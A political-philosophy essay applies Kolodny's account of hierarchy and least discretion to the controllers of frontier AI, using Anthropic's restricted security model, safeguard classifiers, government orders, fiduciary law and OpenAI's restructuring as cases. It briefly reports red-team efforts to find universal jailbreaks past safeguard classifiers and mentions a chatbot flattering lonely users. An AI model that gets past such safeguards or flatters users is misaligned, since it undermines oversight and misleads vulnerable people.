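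One might object that this makes almost everyone with any cultural influence a superior, since a popular novelist also changes how people talk and what they want. Kolodny raises a similar objection to Joshua Cohen's case for democracy at work. Cohen appeals to the right of people in a cooperative activity to help make its rules, which Kolodny criticises because it seems to apply equally to university classes and passenger flights. Kolodny could say that the novelist's power over others is too slight or too well tempered to give anyone a complaint. The same answer may cover much of AI's influence on prose style and taste, but it is less convincing for the rental applicant, who needs somewhere to live.

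Having an effect on people is also different from having power over them. Pettit holds that people who do not know they have the means to interfere with someone do not strictly have the power to do so. If a model made everyone's letters blander and nobody at the developer could have known, its controllers would have changed the culture without having power over it in this sense. Once their researchers could measure the effect and retrain the model, the controllers would have that power, whether or not they used it.

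It is less clear how far this power extends. On Kolodny's theory, people can stand in a hierarchy only if they interact or belong to the same society. If the applicant lives in Nairobi and the controllers live in California, they may do neither, because the controllers' decisions affect her but nothing she does affects them. An applicant in San Francisco who is subject to the same decision would at least share a society with them. It is hard to believe that only the applicant in San Francisco could have a complaint against inferiority. The theory is more plausible if continuing effects in one direction count as a relation.

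### Whether developers only sell a service

A developer might reply that it is only a seller, and that customers are not a shopkeeper's inferiors. Kolodny's account of markets supports this reply. In a one-off exchange, Kolodny says, neither party submits to the other's future direction, and people pay partly so that both can leave without owing each other anything, even gratitude. Which side gains more may also change from one exchange to the next.

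He also doubts that gig work, such as driving for a ride-hailing platform, creates new complaints against inferiority. Drivers may object that a platform uses its market power to lower their pay and make them bear more risk, but he regards these objections as mainly claims to improvement. Users of AI could likewise object to high prices or bad answers without having a complaint about their standing.

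This is convincing for someone who occasionally asks a model for a recipe, but less so for a hospital that relies on one every day. Kolodny exempts the sale of services only when there is a "sufficiently complete contract". His account of the firm, which draws on the economist Ronald Coase, explains why completeness matters. Coase argued that firms exist partly because nobody can write a contract covering everything a worker may need to do. The worker instead agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and the boss fills in the details later.

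A hospital's contract for an AI model can also be incomplete, but here the seller fills in the details. If the developer's staff can change how the model behaves with each update, they continue to decide what the hospital has bought. The developer's controllers have a continuing power over the hospital's doctors, though not the authority they would have over employees, since the doctors do not have to take the developer's orders. Kolodny also cites another economist, Oliver Williamson, on investments that lose value when used elsewhere. Such investments can turn a market with many possible suppliers into one with only a few. A hospital that has rebuilt its records around one model may have few suppliers to choose from, depending on how hard it is to switch.

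In any case, the reply applies only to customers. The rental applicant bought nothing from the developer, and neither did the woman whose opponents had a private system.

### The comparison with an employer

The capitalist firm is the closest case Kolodny has worked out in detail. Bosses can give workers orders, monitor them, change their pay, and promote or dismiss them, and they do this for most of the workers' waking hours. AI controllers are the bosses of their own staff, so his conclusions apply directly to that relationship.

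Kolodny finds that the firm lacks one primary factor, episodic character, because a job is not a chance encounter. Limits of context and content depend on the law. They hold if, for instance, managers can give orders only during working hours and need a good reason to dismiss someone. Escape depends on what the state provides for people who leave, and it is never complete, since most workers who leave one boss need another and may lose the use of skills specific to the old job. The other two factors are present if the state is democratic, because boss and worker are then fellow citizens and have equal opportunities to influence the law that regulates the firm.

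Kolodny concludes that bosses must at least satisfy impersonal justification and least discretion. He does not decide whether workers also have a claim to equal influence, which would mean democracy at work. The conventional view is that they do not, but Kolodny admits that it is unclear why the factors present in a firm should make equal influence in particular unnecessary. One consideration in favour of equal influence is that a boss sets the ends that people work for, which a liberal state mostly leaves to its citizens. Valliere reports two more from the book. Bosses are not subject to the orders they give, and workers who disobey have to answer to managers and not to one another.

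Valliere objects that several of these factors have little effect in practice. Suing a large company takes more time and money than many workers have, and labour departments are usually slow and make narrow decisions. Regulators may be too close to the people they regulate, and workers with equal votes still cannot choose which parties run. Valliere also thinks Kolodny is wrong to focus on individual firms. Better rules might temper the hierarchy inside each firm but leave workers as a class beneath owners as a class, which is more like caste than like subjection to a particular boss.

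The practical objections show that equality at a higher level may temper power less than Kolodny supposes, but it may still temper it somewhat. A law against unfair dismissal helps workers who could never afford to sue, as long as most bosses obey it. The problem with AI controllers is more basic. The applicant in Nairobi is not their fellow citizen and has no vote on the laws that govern a Californian company, although her own government can regulate the agents who use the company's model. For people like her, the two factors Kolodny considers most secure in the firm are weak or missing.

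In other ways, AI controllers have less power than an employer, since they do not set most users' goals or direct most of their day. Their power over each person may be much weaker, but it can extend to far more people.

Kolodny insists that if there is an objection to a social structure, some individual must have it on their own behalf. Having more people under the controllers' power does not necessarily strengthen each person's complaint. The applicant in Nairobi is no more under their power because a million other applicants are under it too. The numbers matter more for comparative power, since someone who can affect a million people has a larger advantage over her than someone who can affect ten.

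### Lazar's account of algorithmic power

The philosopher Seth Lazar also emphasizes scale. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that computational systems, especially those using AI, let fewer people have bigger effects on a wider range of choices in more people's lives. One of his examples is COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. He points out that in the past, no individual could influence bail decisions in several American jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes.

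Lazar places the power with people who act through computational systems, as Kolodny's account requires. He also holds that these systems shape the options people choose among, besides affecting their lives directly, which is close to Kolodny's idea of power over someone's environment. They differ slightly over power that runs in both directions. Lazar defines power as one-way, though he says that little in his argument depends on this. Kolodny requires only an asymmetry, so a user who can embarrass a developer with a bad review may still be the inferior of the people who control that developer.

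Two of Lazar's works also directly cite the literature on equality between persons. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) cites an earlier article by Kolodny on social equality and the justification of democracy. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture, cites Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who argues that equality is about how people stand towards one another and describes employers as private governments.

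Lazar expects generative AI to automate many roles that used to involve accountable human decision-makers. On Kolodny's account, this would change who is above whom. If the agent in Nairobi used to choose tenants personally and now accepts whatever the model recommends, the applicant is less subject to the agent and more subject to the people who decide how the model evaluates her. She may be glad to escape an agent who played favourites. But the people who have power over her are much harder to reach, and they have the same power over applicants at every other agency that uses the model.

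## Impersonal reasons for concentrating control of frontier AI

Controllers of advanced AI can usually offer reasons for their position. They may say that they keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, that someone less careful would otherwise take their place, or that nobody else could pay for the training. If one of these reasons is good enough, and the controllers do no more than it requires, it could answer much of a Nairobi rental applicant's complaint about being under their power.

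### The two-part test

As Valliere states Kolodny's condition, an office has a full impersonal justification only if its existence and function serve impersonal reasons at least as well as any alternative would, and better than any alternative without a similar asymmetry. An office can therefore meet the condition if it only matches a similarly unequal arrangement, but it must do better than a more equal one.

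Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and someone has to decide which organisations may use it. The invented scores below measure how well each arrangement would get the model to people who fix software while keeping it from attackers.

| Who decides | Similar asymmetry? | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's chief executive, alone | This is the office under test | 8 |
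| A government minister, alone | Yes | 6 |
| Everyone who depends on the software, by equal votes on the conditions for access | No | 8 |

The chief executive passes the first part of the test, because no arrangement scores higher than 8. The second part requires the vote to score less than 8, and the chief executive fails it because the vote also scores 8. If the vote scored 7, the chief executive would pass both parts.

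Nobody has scores like these for real arrangements. If each estimate could be wrong by two points, the table would not settle whether the chief executive or the vote does better, and the result would depend on who has the burden of proof. Valliere thinks Kolodny's condition puts that burden on anyone who defends the unequal arrangement. He draws on the philosopher Paul McLaughlin, who objects that people who justify the state by saying it works better than anything else are assuming that the arrangements people know work better than those they don't.

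The objection applies to AI, where outsiders have rarely been allowed to decide who may use a dangerous model. But trying this could do serious harm, since nobody can recall a model once criminals have a copy. It seems reasonable to leave an office in place while there is no time to test the alternatives, but much less reasonable to spend years treating the lack of a test as evidence for keeping it.

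A reason for letting only a few people control a system may also justify less than its defenders think. It may not show that the present controllers should be those people, or that they should control as much as they do. The test covers both gaps, because the alternatives include giving the same powers to someone else and giving the same people fewer powers.

### Preventing misuse

The argument from misuse has four premises:

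1. A model can help people do serious damage that they could not otherwise do.
2. If anyone could use the model freely, some people would use it for this.
3. The damage would be worse than what everyone else loses under a restriction.
4. A restriction works only if a few people control access.

The last premise conflates holding a model with deciding who may use it. Each extra copy of a model is another that someone could steal, which is a good reason for few people to hold copies. It does not follow that few people should decide who may use the model. Similarly, a bank needs to limit who has keys to the vault, but the keyholders need not be the ones who decide how the keys are used.

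The argument also doesn't favour the developer over a public body that could guard the model equally well. It covers only the model's dangerous abilities, so fear of hacking is no reason for a developer to decide what its model will say about divorce.

### Staying ahead of less careful developers

Some developers argue that they should be at the frontier because others will get there anyway. This argument also needs four premises:

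1. Other developers will build equally capable systems whatever this one does.
2. A developer at the frontier can make the outcome safer, for example by helping defenders early.
3. This developer is more careful than whoever would take its place.
4. Its work does not speed up the others so much that the benefit disappears.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to match its strongest hacking model within 6 to 12 months. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that other leading developers have made similar announcements about their own models. The fourth premise is harder to establish, because rivals learn what to aim for when a developer shows what is possible.

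This is the only one of the three arguments that supports control by particular people, but every developer can make it, including those the others consider careless. It also depends on having several developers. If a careful company got so far ahead that nobody could catch up, the first premise would no longer be true and the company would need another reason for its power.

Sometimes the rivals are countries. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Such a lead favours American officials, some of whom are among the controllers, so it is an impersonal reason only to the extent that it protects people generally. The applicant in Nairobi may benefit if the lead prevents attacks on her bank, but she has no obvious interest in which country is ahead.

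### The cost of training

The argument from cost is that frontier training is so expensive that only a few projects can afford it, and that dividing the money among many would leave none at the frontier. So if such systems are worth having, a few people must control them.

These premises show only that there will be few systems. Thousands of people can pay for a single dam and vote on how to run it, so the conclusion follows only with the further premise that a few people have to direct the work.

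Kolodny accepts a reason like this for having bosses. As Valliere describes it, everyone who supplied labour or materials would face high costs if they had to bargain over each transaction, and a boss reduces those costs. Valliere replies that this takes a capitalist economy for granted and then uses hierarchy to solve one of that economy's problems. The argument is limited even if one accepts capitalism. Lower coordination costs are a reason to have a manager during training, but they do not explain why the manager should decide afterwards who may use the result.

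People also say that controllers are entitled to decide because they paid. This reason favours the controllers, so it isn't impersonal. There may be impersonal reasons for the property rules behind it, for instance that people invest more when they expect a return. But those reasons more clearly support letting investors make money than letting them decide what a model does to everyone else.

### Claude Mythos Preview

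When Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available, citing mainly the danger of misuse. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

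Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. These were eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

The reason for this looks impersonal. People who have never heard of Anthropic benefit when someone repairs the software that runs their hospital, and they benefit more if the repair comes before attackers have a similar model. The choice of partners mostly fits this reason, since a flaw in Linux affects far more people than a flaw in a small firm's website. JPMorganChase, however, was the only bank among the named partners. The reason supports giving a large bank access, but it doesn't explain why competing banks, which also have systems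 to protect, should wait.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It explained that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm is a better basis for choosing partners, because someone outside the company could apply it too.

On 11 June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguished finding a flaw from developing an exploit, two abilities that the debate had often confused. An exploit is a way to use a known flaw to make software do something its owners don't allow. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence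 interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a great deal of new money into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

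The jump in exploit development supports Anthropic's case for keeping the model away from attackers, but the doubts about its advantage in finding flaws make it less certain that defenders needed this particular model. If older models would have done nearly as well, Anthropic could have paid for anyone who maintains important software to use those instead, without having to choose partners. However, Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview probably raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which would save defenders time. So the selective programme may have passed the test, but by a smaller margin than the first announcement suggested.

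Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners, but with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

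A week earlier, the company had written that it had not yet developed the highly robust safeguards a general release would need, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. Now it judged its safeguards robust enough. Testers in an external bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past the safeguards), though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The two announcements alone do not show whether the last tests finished that week or the company settled for less than it had wanted.

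Fable 5 also shows how a restriction can be broader than its reason justifies. In April, Anthropic withheld a general-purpose model because it could help hackers attack software, so an accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet could not use it either. This was defensible while nobody could separate the uses. Once classifiers could, the danger of hacking no longer justified withholding the model for other uses. The same reasoning applies to the classifiers. Anthropic admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner, and most biology questions went to the weaker model. A gene-therapy researcher can reasonably expect Anthropic to narrow that restriction as soon as a more precise one would work equally well.

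### Resilience and open models

Another way to reduce the danger from a model is to make its targets harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that go beyond training models to behave well or stopping their spread. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences. Against hacking, this would include faster repairs and good backups.

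If resilience would prevent as much harm as restriction, restriction fails the second part of Kolodny's test, because making backups does not require power over access. Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank conference that many proposed defences against superintelligence would reduce resilience, because they require concentrated corporate and government power. He and Kapoor had set out their general position in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They object to keeping a technology in few hands because, as Batabyal summarises in *Artificial Intelligence*, this creates single points of failure.

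On 12 June, for example, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company suspended both models for all customers, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains. Americans lost access although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's older models remained available, and it later restored the two it had suspended. But for a time, a few people's decisions had removed the strongest version of a tool that others used to defend themselves.

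This could not have happened with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026) criticises Anthropic for refusing to embrace openness and competition. Publishing a model also reduces the asymmetry, because its developers can no longer take it away from people who have a copy. Some inequality remains, since the developers chose the model's default behaviour and people with more computing power can do more with it.

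But publishing a model is irreversible, and people who run their own copy can leave out classifiers like Fable 5's. Resilience also takes time. By June, models could detect so many flaws that Anthropic found the slow part of security work was checking, disclosing and repairing them. A hospital that needs six months to replace its old software is not safe in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, although they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

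Both sides expected cheap and powerful hacking models to spread, and Anthropic described Project Glasswing as a way to prepare institutions for them. They could still disagree about whether software gets safer faster when a few chosen organisations have the best model or when everyone does. The answer may differ for other dangers. People can repair software in days if they have to, but nobody can vaccinate a population against a new virus that quickly, so resilience is a weaker alternative to restriction in biology than in computer security.

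### Who may judge the reasons

In April, most of the evidence for restricting Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, the company restricting it. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* (Marcus) quotes a critic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. But *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, by the software developer Simon Willison, found the risks credible and the restriction a reasonable trade-off.

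A reason can be good even if acting on it benefits the people who give it. Dentists profit from laws against unlicensed dentistry, but the laws also benefit their patients. When Anthropic stops competitors from using Fable 5's answers to train their own models, it prevents the spread of dangerous abilities and also protects its sales. Siegler (2026), in *What if Anthropic is Right?*, observes that many people now assume the company's positions are purely self-serving, and asks what follows if the company is correct. The company's motives affect how far other people should rely on its word, but under Kolodny's test they don't settle whether the office has a good enough reason.

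Independent evidence helps, but a developer can influence it by deciding who gets to test. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute found the model more capable at cyber tasks than earlier ones, although, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, its tests could not show whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The institute needed access to a model that Anthropic controlled, and Epoch AI's review relied partly on results from Anthropic and its partners.

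A reason can hold whether or not anyone can check it, but checking still matters to the theory. The power to decide whether one's own office is justified is a further power over everyone under that office, so it has to pass the same test. It will usually fail, because an outside assessor with the same information could judge at least as well and would leave the holder with less power. An emergency might be an exception, if there is no time to bring anyone else in.

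The assessor also has to be suitable. The US government overruled Anthropic's judgement about Fable 5 in June because of a possible way around the safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* records the company's reply that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. According to Techdirt, the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. ASIS International reported that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain security risk earlier in 2026, until a federal court put the label on hold. A government in a dispute with a developer is not clearly a better judge of the developer's reasons than the developer itself. A court seems more promising, because it normally has no stake in the result and has to explain its decision.

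### When a reason lapses

The test covers how an office functions as well as why it exists, so the justification for an office has to last as long as the office does. If the reason lapses, people have a complaint from then on, though not about the earlier period. For example, if several rivals began selling models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, with no safeguards, withholding Mythos Preview would protect hardly anyone and would mainly give its chosen users an advantage over everyone else.

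In practice, a new model often brings a new reason for concentrating control before the old one has lapsed. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the same division as in June, with Claude Fable 5.1 available to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic opened the programme to more people by letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, but the company still ran it.

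Each of these restrictions may have been reasonable when Anthropic imposed it. Together they give the same people continuous power over who may use the strongest models. The test should apply to that continuous power, which lack of time does little to excuse. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. It did not offer to hand over decisions about access, but a body with the right expertise could presumably make them. If a developer could help set up such a body and does not, it is partly responsible for the lack of an alternative, and that lack should not count in its favour.

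## Fiduciary and professional duties as limits on discretion

Someone put in charge of a dangerous model for a good reason can still use the position for something else. The requirement of least discretion addresses this by tying each decision to the reasons for the office. Wilson calls the requirement "seemingly anodyne", but thinks Kolodny's case for the state and the firm depends on it. Lawyers have long worked on a similar problem with trustees, doctors and company directors, who also hold discretion they are supposed to use for someone else.

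### What least discretion forbids

In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny describes three duties that bosses share with public officials. The first is to make good decisions in the job. A private person may spend an evening helping a nephew with his CV even when the time could do more good elsewhere, but a boss filling a post must not give the nephew's interests any weight. Kolodny derives this duty from impersonal justification.

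The second is to keep improper reasons out of a decision, even when they make no difference to its quality. A boss has good business reasons to fire a worker and equally good reasons to keep him, so either choice would be acceptable. The boss tells the worker that he can stay if he washes the boss's car. The worker is no worse off than if the boss had simply fired him, and perhaps better off, since he can keep the job by washing the car. According to Kolodny, the offer is still wrong because the boss can run the business just as well without caring who washes the car.

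The third duty is to treat like cases alike. Suppose a boss gives one worker two hours of overtime but none to another whose case is the same. The boss could have refused both. But after deciding the first case, the boss uses more discretion than the job needs by deciding the second differently. Kolodny therefore thinks this duty is mainly about keeping the boss from standing above the workers, although it looks like a rule about equality among the workers.

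The same idea explains what is wrong with corruption. An official who takes a bribe to choose between two equally good bridges is corrupt, even though the public does not get a worse bridge. Kolodny argues that the official has let a personal reason into a decision that did not need it, so people are partly under the official and not only under the office. Schmidtz's *An Anatomy of Corruption* also describes corruption as using entrusted discretion for a personal agenda, but treats it as a problem between an organisation and its agent. On Kolodny's account, everyone subject to the official's power has a complaint, including people the official never worked for.

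These duties apply easily to decisions about AI, such as Anthropic's choice of JPMorganChase as its only named banking partner. If a second bank had equally important systems and equally good security, Anthropic's judgement that JPMorganChase qualified should have applied to that bank too. If there had been room for only one of them, a lottery would have involved less discretion than choosing between them.

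Kolodny is unsure about one exception. It seems less objectionable to him for the owner of a small business to hire relatives first and fire them last, though he doesn't say why. The founder of an AI company might want the same latitude. But if the exception exists because a small business has little power over anyone, it does not extend to a company whose decisions affect millions of people.

### What a fiduciary owes

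A fiduciary holds discretion over something that belongs to or matters to another person, the beneficiary. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) sets out the main duties, which are to act with care and to be loyal to the beneficiary's interests. Loyalty usually also means avoiding conflicts of interest and self-dealing, which is using the beneficiary's assets for one's own benefit.

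Suppose a trustee looks after a house for two orphaned children and has to sell it to pay for their schooling. The duty of care requires the trustee to get a proper valuation and advertise the house, and the duty of loyalty requires selling to the highest bidder rather than to a friend. If the trustee buys the house to live in, the children can normally have a court undo the sale, even if the trustee paid exactly what the house was worth, say £300,000, and the children lost nothing.

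A doctor can face a similar conflict. Her patient needs a scan, and she owns a third of one of the town's two clinics, which are equally good and charge the same. She can't stay out of the decision, as the trustee could, because the patient needs her advice. The usual remedy is to tell the patient about her stake and let him choose the clinic. Disclosure works less well for the question of whether he needs a scan at all, since he has to rely on her for the answer.

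Both cases resemble the car wash, because the personal reason is improper even if it doesn't harm the beneficiary. Kolodny's duty concerns what goes on in an official's mind, which a court can't observe. The rule against self-dealing forbids the transaction itself, so nobody has to guess which trustees are honest, although it also prevents some honest trustees from buying a house at a fair price.

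Fiduciary duties and least discretion differ over whose interests count. A trustee who gets an extra £20,000 out of a naive buyer may be perfectly loyal to the children who benefit from the trust, but least discretion requires acting on impersonal reasons, which also include the buyer's interests. A fiduciary duty therefore secures least discretion only if it is owed to everyone whose interests count.

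### Information fiduciaries

Balkin proposes that some online companies should be fiduciaries for the personal information they collect. Today a company can write its own terms of service and reserve the right to change them. Under his proposal, it could not use sensitive information against its users even if its terms contained no such promise. The extent of its duties would depend on the service and how far people had to trust it, not on its size. Balkin thinks these duties would survive a free speech challenge under American law, because a doctor has no constitutional right to reveal a patient's secrets.

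In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin sets out duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, and adds that they must "run with the data", so that anyone who receives the information takes them on too. He says companies also owe these duties to non-users whose data they collect in the course of business.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his debts. If the developer were an information fiduciary, it could not sell this information to lenders or train the model to steer him towards an expensive loan from one of its business partners. The rental applicant in Nairobi might have some protection too, since the agent passes her details to the developer's model. But a duty of loyalty is hard to apply to her case, because if twenty people want one flat, using their information to help one of them works against the other nineteen. They need the developer to be impartial, which is closer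 to Kolodny's duty to treat like cases alike.

Lina Khan and David Pozen think the whole approach is mistaken. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they agree that large platforms do harm that calls for legal intervention, but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right remedy. Their main example is Facebook. In *Symposium*, a summary of the argument, they point out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. The company's income comes from advertisers, so it has little economic incentive to put users first.

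Balkin replies that his model is fully consistent with duties to shareholders. This seems right as a matter of law. Directors may not break pollution laws to raise profits, and if Congress made disloyalty to users illegal, they could not use that to raise profits either. But a company that loses money every day by keeping the duty would still have good reason to interpret it as narrowly as possible.

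Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook is unlike a doctor because it provides a communications network, not expert judgement. This objection is weaker against AI developers. A model that reads someone's blood test and suggests what to do next gives individual advice, and the user may have to reveal a lot to get it. The conflict with shareholders may also be milder where users pay for the service themselves.

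Their remaining objection is harder to answer. In a passage quoted in Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they write that the model "could cure at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms. They fear it would make people complacent about the platforms' market dominance. Balkin agrees that fiduciary duties are no substitute for competition law. In Kolodny's terms, the duties would affect how controllers use their power without reducing it.

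### Charters, missions and who can enforce them

The directors of an ordinary company are already fiduciaries, but for its shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should also consider the harm they did to shareholders' other investments. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected this, holding that directors owe duties to their own corporation and to its stockholders as investors in that corporation.

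This kind of loyalty prevents directors from enriching themselves, but it does not make their power impersonal. Some controlling shareholders of AI developers are AI controllers, so directors who serve them faithfully serve people who already stand above everyone else. On Kolodny's account, a firm's efficiency can justify a boss's decisions only as far as that efficiency serves the public interest, which includes fairness to people who bear the burdens.

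The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* explains that a public benefit corporation must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders and publish an annual report on the benefits it provides. However, the board decides how to weigh these interests and what to report. It may therefore have more discretion than an ordinary board, because it can defend almost any decision as serving either profit or the public.

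Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 it described a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Having trustees with no financial stake is a sensible precaution against self-dealing, but it does not give outsiders a way to enforce the company's purpose.

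OpenAI has a more elaborate arrangement. It began as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation with the same mission. Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) records that OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that Delaware examined whether the profit motive would dilute the safety mission and whether the nonprofit would stay in control.

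The two states obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, considers the most important to be that the corporation's directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. If a month of extra tests would cost $200 million in sales, the directors may not count that loss when they decide whether the model needs the tests. This restriction is very close to Kolodny's duty to keep out improper reasons, and stricter than a rule that only required them to give safety more weight.

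The rule has two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide which decisions are about safety. If the directors treat a chatbot's habit of flattering lonely people as product design, they may consider the revenue it brings in. Second, the mission leaves many decisions open. Two directors who care only about humanity could disagree about whether to spend scarce computing power on malaria research or on free access for schools.

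Enforcement differs from duty to duty. The table includes Balkin's proposal for comparison.

| Duty | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' ordinary duties | Care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders | Shareholders, usually by suing on the company's behalf |
| A Delaware public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests | Weighing shareholders' returns against the stated benefit and the interests of people the company affects | Shareholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, with $2 million of shares if that is less |
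| OpenAI's rule for safety and security | Considering only the mission | The attorneys general who obtained the rule, and the Foundation through its control of the corporation |
| Balkin's information duties | Confidentiality, care and loyalty in using personal data | Users, if courts or legislators adopted the proposal |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) mentions that the Foundation's powers include halting the release of a model, and calls the final arrangement a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board when the new structure began, so they would often have been checking their own decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, the professor who heads the safety committee, would attend the corporation's board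 meetings and receive all the safety information its directors get. This gives one person outside that board the information he needs to review its decisions.

Attorneys general are the only people in the table who enforce an existing duty on the public's behalf. They are a better check than shareholders, who may profit from a breach. But they represent two American states, and someone in Nairobi who thinks OpenAI has broken its promise to humanity can't make them act on a complaint. Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has no charitable assets for them to protect.

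### Licences, codes and expulsion

If a hospital's chief executive ordered a surgeon to operate on a patient who had refused, the surgeon would almost certainly decline. A surgeon who obeyed could lose the right to practise anywhere in the country. The chief executive could look for another surgeon, but any other surgeon would face the same risk. In this way a profession can limit the discretion of people who don't belong to it.

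AI development mostly lacks the means to enforce professional duties. Nobody needs a licence to train a model. Each developer writes its own policies, so an engineer who changes jobs comes under different rules. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics and can expel members who violate it, but people don't need to be members to build models. A researcher fired for hiding a dangerous test result could start at a rival company the next week.

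In July 2026, the US Congress (2026) considered a bill that would stop chatbot providers from implying that a model's answers are equivalent to those of a licensed doctor, lawyer or accountant. It would also stop them from claiming that users' chats are confidential. These provisions would protect people from trusting a chatbot for the wrong reasons, but they would not give developers a professional's duties, such as the duty to keep users' confidences that Balkin proposes.

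Licensing engineers could restrain the people who control AI, many of whom never train a model themselves. An executive who wanted a model to have a hidden instruction to favour political allies would have to find engineers willing to risk their careers. This protection would weaken if AI systems did the engineering, since they have no licence to lose. A profession can also use its rules to keep out competitors, and licensing could increase the power of a few large developers if most of the people writing the profession's rules came from them. Licensing seems worth trying with a few clear prohibitions, such as a ban on concealing test results, before anyone attempts a full code of conduct for such a new field.

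### Public office as a trust

A doctor or lawyer owes loyalty mainly to one patient or client at a time, so public office may be a better model for people whose decisions affect everyone. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature has "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". On this view, officials hold their power in trust for the public, and a minister who sells a permit for personal gain is like a trustee who buys the house he manages for children.

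Newhouse (2014), in *Institutional Corruption*, develops a fiduciary theory from the work of the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Thompson studied how institutions can drift from their purpose even when nobody in them takes a bribe. An AI developer could have this problem if it paid its safety staff a bonus for every release that went out on time. Each of them might report honestly, but they would lose the bonus if they found a problem that delayed the release.

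Elizabeth Anderson's work suggests how to make duties of office part of daily routine. In *Expanding the Egalitarian Toolbox* (2008), she argues that some production needs people to give orders, and that egalitarians should then tame the hierarchy instead of trying to abolish it. One of her tools is bureaucracy, in which written rules specify which orders subordinates have to obey, and superiors can use the powers of a post only for its purposes. In a later passage that Kolodny quotes, she calls employers' regulation of workers more "minute, exacting, and sweeping" than almost anything a democratic state imposes. The contrast between rule-bound authority and this broad control matters for AI companies, which may prize speed and informality. A founder acting alone can settle an argument faster than a committee that has to follow written rules, but it is harder for anyone to tell whether the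 decision followed from the company's purpose or from the founder's mood.

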